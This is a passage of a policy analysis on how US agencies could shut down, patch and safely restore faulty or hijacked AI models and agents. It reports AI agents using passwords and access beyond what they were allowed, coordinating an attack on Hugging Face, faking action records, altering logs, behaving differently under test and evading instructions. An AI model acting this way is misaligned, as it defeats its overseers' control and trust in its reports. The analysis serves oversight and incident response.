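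How agencies interpret "principal basis" could matter even more. OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a tool can still have a large effect on who gets the job. OPM's reading is reasonable if the official actually does the review. If staff cuts turn the review into a formality, the AI's output becomes the principal basis for the decision, and the agency should apply the seven practices.

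The memo is less useful for the other hypothetical cases. Its definition of AI risk covers inaccurate or discriminatory output and attempts to manipulate a model, but leaves out the security of the data that agencies give a model. If a model suspected of hidden aims only drafted routine letters, it would probably not count as high-impact. If there was also too little evidence for an emergency directive, no existing rule would force the agency to stop using the model.

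OMB could write a new rule for such a model. When Congress banned TikTok from government devices in December 2022, it gave OMB 60 days to develop standards for removing the app, according to a note in the U.S. Code. OMB could probably move faster if it had to, but it has no standing process for issuing orders overnight.

### Orders from the president

The president can act within hours. One way is to tell the Secretary of Homeland Security to use the directive power, which section 3553 makes subject to the president's direction. His direction doesn't extend that power, however. CISA couldn't issue an emergency directive about the benefits model on its own, so he couldn't have it issue one either.

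The President can order agency heads directly, without relying on section 3553. In February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Several civilian agencies complied within days, but a court later found that eight agencies had acted unlawfully. A temporary order to stop using one model, based on documented test results and not on the supplier's public criticism, would be much easier to defend.

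## What disconnecting or patching an AI system would involve

Staff at each agency have to find an AI system and turn it off, whether the order to stop it comes from the president or from CISA. How they do that depends on where the model runs and what it can access. An agency may run a model itself, use a hosted one, switch on an AI feature in its office software, or give an agent its own accounts. Some products combine these, such as an agent that relies on a hosted model.

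Staff could usually disconnect the system within hours of finding it. Deciding whether a repaired system is safe to reconnect would take much longer, because no simple check can confirm that a model's behavior has changed.

### A model that an agency runs itself

The closest match to SolarWinds' Orion is a model whose weights an agency has downloaded and runs on its own servers. CISA could identify the model by its name, version and the hash of the weights file, and staff could search for exact copies. But an agency that had trained the model further on its own data, or compressed it to run on cheaper machines, would have a different file and find no match. The order would therefore have to cover every model derived from the named one.

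Staff disconnect the model by stopping the program that runs it and taking the machine off the network. The developer probably can't do this for them, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Defense Department.

Staff should isolate the model and keep its file. According to the National Archives, AI software is a federal record if an agency wrote it, paid a contractor to write it, or changed a commercial product so much that the code is unique. Deleting such a model without an approved schedule could be illegal, and a directive can require only lawful actions. Investigators will also want the file, because there may be little else to examine. In *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, from NIST's May 2026 workshop, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral" and "often unlogged".

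After an agency shuts down a model, backups and other teams' copies will still exist, and programs that sent work to the model will start to fail. Some programs may switch automatically to a second model, and the agency could then be relying on one that nobody has tested for the job.

### A hosted model

An agency using a hosted model has no file to check. CISA would have to identify the model by its supplier, service and version label, but the supplier might change the model without changing the label. The same model can also reach an agency by several routes, such as directly from its developer, through a cloud company or inside a contractor's product, and blocking one route would leave the others open. FedRAMP points out that many cloud companies run separate commercial and federal versions of a service, so CISA would also need to specify which of these the order covers.

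An agency disconnects a hosted model by canceling the access keys that the agency's programs use and blocking the supplier's address on its network. This takes minutes if staff know where all the keys are. The supplier could cut off every agency at once, but CISA can only ask it to do so.

CISA would therefore need to reach the supplier quickly, which has been a problem before. FedRAMP's messages about the September 2025 order on Cisco firewalls "systematically failed to reach" cloud companies because of neglected inboxes (FedRAMP, 2026). In FedRAMP's first contact test, in March 2026, 80% of 635 cloud services responded (*Testing Readiness*, 2026). By July the figure was 99%, and the ten services that failed faced losing their certification. That is a big improvement, but answering a test email is much easier than shutting down a model.

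CISA should also be careful about how agencies interpret a cloud company's failure to respond. In October 2025, for the directive on F5 equipment, FedRAMP told agencies to assume that a company was unaffected if it had not responded. When a hosted model might be leaking data, it is safer to assume that a company that has not responded is affected.

Canceling a key stops new requests, but jobs already in the supplier's queue may keep running, and the supplier still has whatever data the agency sent. The supplier's logs may be the only full record of what happened. Under National Archives guidance, information "passively retained" by a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily a record that the agency has received. Records law therefore might not require the agency to save this information, so CISA should tell agencies to request a copy before the supplier deletes it.

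### An AI feature inside office software

A word processor or email program may include an AI assistant, and its supplier may use different models for different tasks. As with Log4j, an agency may not know it has the faulty component. It would be more practical for CISA to ask the supplier which features use the faulty model, and to name those features rather than the model.

If the software has a setting for it, an administrator can turn off the assistant for the whole agency while keeping email and documents working, which fits the requirement to use the least intrusive means. Without such a setting, the agency would need the supplier's help or would have to remove software that its staff use all day.

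FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. His examples included Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office programs.

Turning off the assistant doesn't remove its work. Its summaries and drafts stay in agency files, often with nothing to show that AI wrote them, and a meeting summary may have become the official record. Any email rules it created may keep running. If the assistant had been inventing facts, the agency would have to decide how many months of documents to check.

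### An agent with its own accounts

Taking one machine off the network may not stop an agent, because what it can do depends on its accounts and permissions. Kyriakos Lambros of the AI security company Zenity argued in his abstract for the NIST workshop that responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorized to do, and that isolating part of the network is not enough.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the May guidance that CISA helped write, recommends that agencies give each agent its own identity and unique keys, keep a registry of approved agents, and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. An agency that did this could respond to a directive with a list of accounts to suspend. If agents instead shared passwords with employees, disabling those passwords would lock the employees out too.

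Suspending the accounts may not stop all of the agent's activity. The guidance describes agents that create sub-agents, sometimes without the operator being able to see them, and systems that check an agent's permissions only at startup and then rely on the stored answer. Canceling a permission on such a system might have no effect until someone restarts the system. Staff would therefore need to end the agent's active sessions, restart any system that stores permissions, and look for anything the agent had started.

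The timing of a shutdown also matters. Robert Saul, who leads a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote for the workshop that responders may have to choose between killing an agent in the middle of a task, rolling back its model and isolating its source of information while other systems depend on it. If an agent stops halfway through a batch of payments and someone reruns the whole batch, some people could get paid twice. An agent that is doing no immediate damage should probably finish its current step before responders stop it.

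Disconnecting or patching the agent will not undo the changes it made to records. Those changes may be hard to find, because the logs show an approved account doing things it had permission to do.

### What the federal AI inventories record

Agencies would need to know where they use the faulty product, and the obvious place to look is the inventory of AI uses that each one compiles every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out the possible fields, which include:

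- the purpose of the AI and its stage, from development to retirement
- the supplier's name
- the name of the authorized computer system it belongs to
- whether it involves personal information
- a contact email address.

There is no field for the model's version, an agent's accounts and permissions, or the services that depend on it. The contact address may be the most useful entry in an emergency.

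Agencies can report 20 common uses of AI in bulk, unless a use is high-impact. Most are minor, like scheduling meetings, but the list also includes sorting email, writing code and managing security controls, where a faulty AI system could do serious damage. A bulk entry gives very little detail. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency, listed "Microsoft 365 apps" for editing images, with 1–100 users, in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025).

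Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases, including 445 high-impact ones. A use case is a particular purpose, so one product can appear many times and one entry can cover thousands of users. FedScoop reported that about 9% of the use cases had been retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of those with deployment information were pilots or not yet deployed. Government Executive counts 56 participating agencies, while Brookings counts 41.

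The inventory is also slow to reflect changes. Agencies had to publish their 2025 lists by January 28, 2026, and when Government Executive wrote about the combined version, OMB had last updated it on April 14. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year but generally doesn't require it. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the Small Business Administration published its first list two months late. The agency's inspector general then found that the list omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. An agent that an agency adopted in the summer could easily be missing from every public list in December.

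### How far agencies share the same suppliers

Government Executive counted 102 use cases that relied on a version of Copilot and 25 that relied on Claude. Copilot's share is under 3% of the inventory, but that surely understates how much agencies depend on it, because they can report general office use in bulk.

*The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register built from OMB's data, shows that agencies filled in the supplier field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, sometimes with placeholders such as "Not available". Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave that information. An entry that names a contractor may not reveal whose model the contractor's product uses.

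The inventory and Ueland's figures are decent evidence that many agencies rely on the same few chatbots, but they can't show how many services would stop if one model went offline. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services had to ask its own employees that question about Claude.

CISA could fix part of this problem before an emergency by asking each agency for a short, private list of its AI agents, with each agent's model, its accounts and the services that depend on it. CISA would have to protect the list carefully, since it would also be useful to an attacker.

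### Quick repairs and slow ones

Agencies may not have to keep an AI system offline until its developer has trained a better model. Several repairs are much faster than retraining, though the times here are rough estimates.

| Repair | Who can make it | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The agency | Minutes | It only stops actions that someone thought to block |
| Return to an earlier version | The supplier, or an agency running its own model | Minutes to hours | The earlier version may have the same fault |
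| Add a filter or a new instruction | The supplier or the agency | Hours to days | Different wording may get around it |
| Retrain the model | Usually the developer | Weeks to months | Training may introduce new faults |

Removing permissions is the most dependable of these because other software enforces the limit. If a database rejects the agent's login, the block doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Staff can also test the change by trying the forbidden action.

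Rolling back a model to an earlier version works best when the fault appeared suddenly after an update. But rolling back the model alone would not remove anything an attacker had planted in an agent's instructions, tools or stored memory.

### Why a fix is hard to confirm

The NSA could check that SolarWinds had removed the malicious code from Orion, but nobody can check in the same way that a model's tendency to misuse passwords is gone, because that tendency isn't located in a few lines of code. A hash can confirm that an agency has installed the new weights file, but not how the new model behaves. The May guidance suggests that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, but that wouldn't show how they behave either.

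Testing AI agents has serious limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that small changes in wording can affect the results of many existing tests, and that these tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They concluded that such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Agents may also behave differently during a test, or take different actions when given what appears to be the same instruction twice.

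An agent can behave normally during tests and still have a rare fault that causes problems in use. Suppose an agent misuses a password in one task out of every 1,000. Testers who ran 300 tasks would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If 20 agencies each gave the agent 500 tasks a day, it would misuse a password about ten times a day.

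Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on fixes that rely on instructions. Telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real person made no difference when the UK's AI Security Institute replayed its July incident. The replay covered one model in one scenario, and the institute was studying the failure rather than testing a fix. The May guidance also warns that agents pursuing a goal may bypass their system's instructions, and that input controls only partly reduce the risks.

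A directive should therefore require limits on what the system can do, and treat changes to the model's behavior as helpful but optional. Those limits would be a problem for a model that needs wide access to be useful, but such a model is also the most dangerous to reconnect just because it passed a test.

### Blocking traffic without waiting for agencies

An emergency directive still depends on agencies to carry it out. When that would be too slow, section 3553(h)(3) of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security use the department's own intrusion detection and prevention tools to protect agency systems. The Secretary must first determine that:

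- the threat to agency systems is imminent
- a directive of either kind is not reasonably likely to produce a timely response
- the danger outweighs the harm that using the tools would probably cause.

Before acting, the Secretary must notify OMB's director and the head and chief information officer of each affected agency, but doesn't need their consent. The Secretary must also notify Congress within seven days of acting. The department must follow procedures it has already drawn up and submitted to Congress. The Secretary can't delegate the decision, even to CISA's director.

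The Secretary could probably use this power to block traffic to a hosted model, even if a supplier objected that an agency's requests to a service it pays for are not an intrusion. A related reporting requirement in the U.S. Code describes the tools as blocking traffic "associated with cybersecurity risk" to or from agency systems. Traffic carrying stolen files to a hijacked model would fit that description. The case for blocking would be weaker if the model was only giving bad answers.

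The practical limits are more serious. The tools belong to a program that PYMNTS describes as monitoring federal traffic for known threats, so the department itself would have to add the model's address to the list. A large cloud company may run many services from the same addresses, so a block could cut off some that agencies need. Traffic between a hosted agent and an agency's cloud email might never cross a network that the tools monitor. Blocking would also not stop a model on the agency's own servers, and it might cut staff off from the supplier's control panel, which they need to cancel access keys.

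The power would be most useful overnight or on a weekend, against a hosted model that had its own address and was taking data. Even then, it would give agencies only a few hours to cancel the keys and suspend the accounts themselves.

### A hypothetical order for a faulty agent

Suppose 20 civilian agencies use the same agent to prepare case files. It runs on a FedRAMP-certified hosted model and has its own accounts at each agency. At 9 a.m., one agency reports that the agent found an administrator's password in an old document and used it to open a restricted personnel database. By noon, a second agency reports the same behavior. There is no sign of an attacker, but with two agencies affected, CISA can probably treat this as a substantial threat.

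CISA issues an emergency directive at 2 p.m. and immediately notifies OMB and the agency heads. The directive covers every version of the agent, because nobody knows the cause yet, including copies that contractors run for agencies. It excludes other products that use the same underlying model, since nothing suggests they share the fault. CISA sends the directive to all of the roughly 100 civilian agencies, because the supplier's list of 20 customers may omit agencies that use the agent through a contractor.

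| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | Stop giving the agent new tasks, and remove its access to stored passwords and restricted databases |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | Copy the evidence to storage that the agent can't reach |
| Tuesday, 8 p.m. | Suspend the agent's accounts, end its sessions, cancel its keys, stop any sub-agents, and change any administrator passwords it could have read |
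| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Send CISA a first report, even if they found no copies |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | Change all other passwords the agent could have read, and search for logins it made as someone else |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Send a second report on altered records, unfinished tasks and affected services |
| The following Tuesday | CISA reviews whether it can narrow the order |
| After 14 days | The order expires unless CISA renews it and explains why |

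The 8 p.m. deadline is ambitious. Agencies took up to three days to get Orion offline, and some would miss a six-hour deadline. The 3 p.m. step matters more because it removes the most dangerous access. One administrator could do it at an agency that knew where to find the agent's permissions.

Agencies remove that access before they copy the evidence, so the agent can do less harm while they work. If it is still causing damage, they should suspend it at once and accept that they may lose some evidence. Otherwise they save its instructions, the documents it read, a timestamped list of its actions, its stored memory, its version and its permissions. They also ask the supplier in writing to keep its own logs. Some agencies will have little to save. The National Archives notes that some AI products let users turn off the audit trail, and Lambros warned that investigations collapse if nobody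 captured in advance the information needed to reproduce an event.

FedRAMP relays the order to the supplier. The 47 hours FedRAMP allowed for February's Cisco order would be too long here, so CISA also calls the supplier and asks it to suspend the agent for all federal customers. If the supplier agrees, most of the danger could be over by Tuesday evening. Agencies would still have to change the passwords, since the agent might have copied them into its notes or sent them elsewhere.

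### Exemptions for essential services

One of the 20 agencies uses the agent to process emergency housing aid, and stopping it might leave families without a place to stay. CISA could exempt the agency if its head signs a request that explains the harm and names the person responsible. The agent could then read case files but not change them, and an employee would have to approve each payment. The exemption would last 72 hours, and the agency could renew it once. Every agency would still have to change passwords and remove the agent's access to restricted databases.

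Approval may become a formality if the agency has already cut the people who used to do this work, a problem that Will reported at the Agriculture Department. Such an agency should move staff from other work or delay less urgent cases before it asks to keep the agent running.

### Conditions for return

CISA would let an agency reconnect the agent once it had met these conditions:

1. The agent has its own account with only the access it needs, and staff have confirmed that restricted databases refuse its login.
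2. The agency has changed every password the agent could have read, and has checked for altered records.
3. The supplier has explained what it changed and given the new version a label that agencies can check.
4. Testers have repeated the original task, with variations, without seeing the fault again. The 20 agencies could share 3,000 test runs, or 150 each.
5. The agency keeps logs that the agent can't alter, and its systems suspend the agent automatically if it tries a forbidden login.
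6. The agency head has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

The first and fifth conditions matter most because they would limit the damage even if the supplier's repair failed. The fourth can reveal a bad repair but can't prove that a good one will last.

Agencies would then restore the agent in stages, as the May guidance recommends for new agents. For the first week, it might have permission only to read files. For the second, it might make changes in one office with an employee's approval. If the fault came back at any agency, CISA would order all 20 to suspend the agent again, and they would already have the list of accounts.

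## Systems and companies the directives cannot reach

CISA's order would not cover the Army or a state benefits office if either used the same faulty agent as those 20 civilian agencies. It would not bind the agent's developer either. CISA could ask them all to follow its instructions, but a directive's legal force depends mostly on who runs the system and for whom.

| Who runs the system | Can a CISA directive reach it? | Who else can order a fix |
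|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency, for ordinary work | Yes | The agency head or the president |
| A contractor, on a civilian agency's behalf | Yes, through the agency | The agency, as far as its contract allows |
| Any agency, if it is a national security system | No | The NSA's director, or a committee on these systems |
| The Defense Department or an intelligence agency, if a breach would cripple its mission | No | The same |
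| Congress or the federal courts | No | Their own officials |
| A state government | No | State officials |
| An AI developer, for private customers or its own research | No | Usually nobody, though the Commerce Department forced two models offline in June 2026 |

### Military, intelligence and classified systems

Section 3553(d) excludes national security systems from CISA's authority. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* defines them mainly by their function, such as intelligence work, making and breaking codes, military command, and operating weapons. The definition also covers systems that agencies must always protect as classified. Systems critical to a military or intelligence mission count too, unless they handle routine business like payroll or logistics.

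Subsection (e) also excludes systems that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or their contractors run, if a breach of the information on them would have a "debilitating impact" on the organization's mission.

The boundary only roughly follows the line between civilian and military agencies. The State Department is a civilian agency, but its classified networks are national security systems, so CISA could order it to turn off an AI assistant on its ordinary network but not on a classified one. By contrast, a minor Defense Department website might fall outside both exclusions. Read literally, section 3553 would then let CISA issue a directive about it, but in practice CISA addresses its directives to civilian agencies.

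### The NSA's power to issue directives

The NSA can issue very similar orders for national security systems. Under President Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) gave the NSA's director the power to issue both emergency and binding operational directives. President Trump rescinded that memorandum on June 12, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026).

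Under the new memorandum, the NSA's director can still issue emergency directives. Standing directives now come from the Committee on National Security Systems, whose four members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA. Both the NSA and the committee can require "any lawful action" regarding a system's operation, the same phrase Congress used for CISA.

The NSA's emergency power is slightly broader than CISA's. Biden's memorandum copied the statute's trigger of a threat, vulnerability or incident, but Trump's replaced "incident" with "risk". The NSA can also act on intelligence that an adversary is able to attack and intends to. The NSA would therefore have a better case than CISA for an order about a model that researchers suspect of hidden aims, although the risk would still have to pose a substantial threat.

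The NSA's power is also less secure, because it comes from a presidential memorandum, which a president can withdraw at any time. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* makes each agency head responsible for protecting that agency's national security systems and following the standards that apply "as directed by the President". Congress also let the heads of intelligence agencies exempt their systems from the NSA's minimum security requirements, with an annual report to Congress. The exemption seems to cover standing requirements but not emergency directives.

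The last section of Trump's memorandum also forbids any implementation measure that would impede military or intelligence activities. A commander who relied on an AI model might cite this section to resist an order to turn the model off. The NSA could answer that a hijacked model would impede the mission more, but the two sides would lose time arguing.

### How the two sides coordinate

Biden's memorandum required the NSA and DHS to share their directives with each other immediately. The recipient then had seven days to tell the president's national security adviser whether it would adopt the same requirements, and why. Requiring an answer helps, but seven days is slow for responding to a hijacked agent.

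Trump's memorandum contains no such duty. It says only that the NSA's director "may" work with CISA, and it lets CISA's director recommend an adviser to the committee. The old procedures might survive in some form, because the committee had until September 10 to decide which of the NSA's earlier policies to keep. CISA and the NSA also cooperate, and wrote the May and October guidance on AI agents together. But a written duty to share would still be useful when the same hosted model serves civilian and military users.

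### GenAI.mil

Much federal AI use is outside CISA's reach, including the military's GenAI.mil service. The Defense Department launched it in December 2025 for troops, civilian employees and contractors. It offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, mainly for office work.

By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day, and staff had created 100,000 agents with it, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title, from another senior official. The figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, because a service can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. On either figure, more than half the department's personnel have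 used it.

GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified network and handles much routine work, so it may not meet the strict definition of a national security system. But a breach of a service that so many personnel use could well have a debilitating impact, which would put the service outside CISA's authority under subsection (e). The department also plans to offer these models on its secret and top-secret networks, where the exclusion clearly applies.

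If an attacker tampered with a model that both civilian agencies and the military used, CISA's directive would apply only to the civilian agencies, and every GenAI.mil user would stay connected until the NSA or the Defense Department acted. The department might remove the model faster than the civilian agencies, because it could do so from one shared portal, but finding out what 100,000 AI agents had done would take much longer.

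### Congress, the courts and the states

CISA can send a directive only to the head of an "agency", which in this part of the law means a body in the executive branch or an independent regulator. A Senate office or a federal court therefore decides for itself whether to stop using a chatbot. This leaves a gap in security, but the limit is sensible because an executive agency that could switch off the computers of Congress or the courts would have power over the two branches that are supposed to check it.

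CISA's directives do not bind state governments either, even when they run programs the federal government pays for. The Social Security Administration might have to disconnect a faulty AI agent while a state office kept using the same agent to process Medicaid claims. CISA could warn the state and offer help. If the state's system connected to a federal database, CISA could also order the federal agency to cut the connection, because the order would apply to the agency's own system.

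### Where a contractor's duty begins and ends

Suppose a company handles student loan payments for the Education Department and also runs payroll for a supermarket chain. The loan system operates on the department's behalf, so a directive can require the department to get it patched. The directive doesn't cover the payroll system, even if that system has the same flaw and sits in the same building. If both services share a computer, subsection (h)(4) limits the directive to the portion that serves the department.

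The directive binds the department but not the company, so the next step depends on their contract. If the contract lets the department demand a fix or suspend the service, a directive can require the department to do so. If not, the department can stop sending data and disconnect. The company would probably patch both systems anyway, since leaving a known flaw in one of them would be foolish.

The same test gives four different answers for an AI developer that supplies the Labor Department:

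- **A copy of the model on the department's own servers.** The directive applies in full, because the department runs the system.
- **A separate government service that the developer runs under contract.** This almost certainly operates on the department's behalf, so the directive reaches it through the department.
- **An ordinary commercial subscription.** The developer could argue that it runs the service for itself and only sells access. CISA could still order the department to stop using it, but would have a weaker claim to control anything on the developer's computers.
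- **The developer's public chatbot, training systems and test environments.** The directive doesn't apply, however much business the developer does with the government.

CISA can make every civilian agency stop using a model, but it can't make the developer withdraw the model, repair it or shut it down. Repairs are especially awkward if government and private customers share one set of weights, because retraining the model would change the product for everyone. The developer might still cooperate to keep its federal customers and its FedRAMP certification, but that incentive is weaker for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

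### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security relies on developers' cooperation. Section 3, as the Federal Register prints it, told several agencies, including the NSA and CISA, to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to:

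- ask the government whether its model meets that definition
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. The larger problem for an emergency is that all three steps come before release. Even if every developer took part, the order would not let CISA require a developer to fix a model that went wrong later.

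Even these terms met resistance. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for May 21, but the order "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls" (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump signed it 12 days later, and the text was nearly identical to a leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The calls seem to have delayed the order without changing it much, but a mandatory version would probably meet stronger opposition.

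### How export controls took two models offline

Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it had another way to compel a developer to act. Amazon researchers had found a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. On June 12, the Commerce Department then told the company that it needed a license to export or transfer Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

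The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night. The department lifted the controls later in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

This was faster than most of CISA's disconnections, but it is a poor model for AI incidents. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely legal basis as a 2018 export law, which Commerce has often used for private letters about selling chip technology to China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order "unprecedented" and criticizes one-off private orders for not informing the public about the threat. By contrast, CISA must give reasons for its emergency directives, and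 it usually publishes them. Export law is also poorly suited to a case where an American agency's AI agent deletes the agency's own records, since the harm doesn't involve foreign access.

### A congressman's request for OpenAI's logs

The government also has trouble getting information from developers. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI about the July incidents and requested its logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 without releasing them. In a letter two days later, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and set a new deadline of September 15.

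OpenAI had pointed to a conference presentation, its blog post and reviews by METR and by Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI risks. Casar objected that the two organizations had only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI also hadn't said whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident.

The partial disclosures are a good reason to seek fuller ones. According to Casar's letter, they revealed that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the company let its tests continue both times.

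Publishing every log could expose passwords and working attack methods, so OpenAI had some reason to refuse. Giving the logs to CISA in confidence would avoid most of that risk, but CISA can't use its directive power to require it. Casar couldn't compel OpenAI either, because congressional subpoena power belongs to committees rather than individual members. If a civilian agency had been running the agents, CISA could have ordered it to hand over its logs. Since 2021, section 3553 has also let agency heads share security information with DHS even when other laws would restrict it.

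### Proposals for mandatory incident reporting

In October 2026 the White House moved toward requiring AI developers to report incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force put Emil Michael, the Defense Department official who had negotiated with Anthropic, in charge of designing a process. It is unclear what law would require developers to comply.

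Hoefer argues that collected reports would show which safeguards fail repeatedly and give evaluators and insurers evidence from real events. He favors including near-misses, as the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA does. That guidance also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. An incident can meet this definition without harming outsiders. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, so a reporting rule for AI incidents would need to cover those separately.

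The main argument against broad reporting is that it could discourage honesty. A plaintiff or prosecutor may be able to use a candid report to show exactly what a company knew and when. Congress could keep the reports out of lawsuits, but people harmed by a model might then lose evidence they need. Developers may also hesitate to confide in Michael after the department's treatment of Anthropic.

A reporting deadline also does little if the developer notices the problem late. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Immediate reporting would have shortened the delay by days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

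One of several bills before Congress, introduced on June 25, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A bipartisan House bill would require accident reports to a Commerce Department center and audits by outside organizations, with penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to its audits and demands for data. CISA would need copies of those reports to act on them quickly.

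Senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Eleven AI bills, including one on incident reporting, cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

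Some states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). State laws can produce useful information, but they can't give CISA any power over a developer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the proposal closest to an emergency directive for developers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. The incident added urgency to the bill, but the text's earlier date suggests it didn't inspire it.

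A bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

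*Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. CISA would write the detailed rules. A company without a working kill switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day.

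Supporters of the bill argue that no current law guarantees that a developer can turn off a model that gets out of control. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026). The bill would also solve much of CISA's practical problem, because one order to the developer of a hosted model could protect civilian agencies, the military, the states and private customers at once.

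That reach is also the main danger. Hospitals and public services might lose the model along with everyone else, although an order to slow or limit it could do less damage. An attacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same outage. An administration could also misuse the power against a company it disliked, which is a real concern after the ban on Anthropic. Requiring it to consult two other members of the same administration is a weak safeguard against such misuse.

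The bill may also miss important cases. An unreleased model, like those that broke into Hugging Face, earns no revenue, so CISA would have to clarify whether the $500 million test excludes it. A developer also can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

A narrower law might work better as a first step. Congress could let CISA order a developer that sells to civilian agencies to suspend a model for those agencies and preserve its logs. The orders would last a few days at a time, and a court would review them quickly. Private customers would keep their service, and CISA would no longer have to wait for each agency to find and cancel its own access. But this law wouldn't have stopped the summer's break-ins, because those agents weren't serving any customer.
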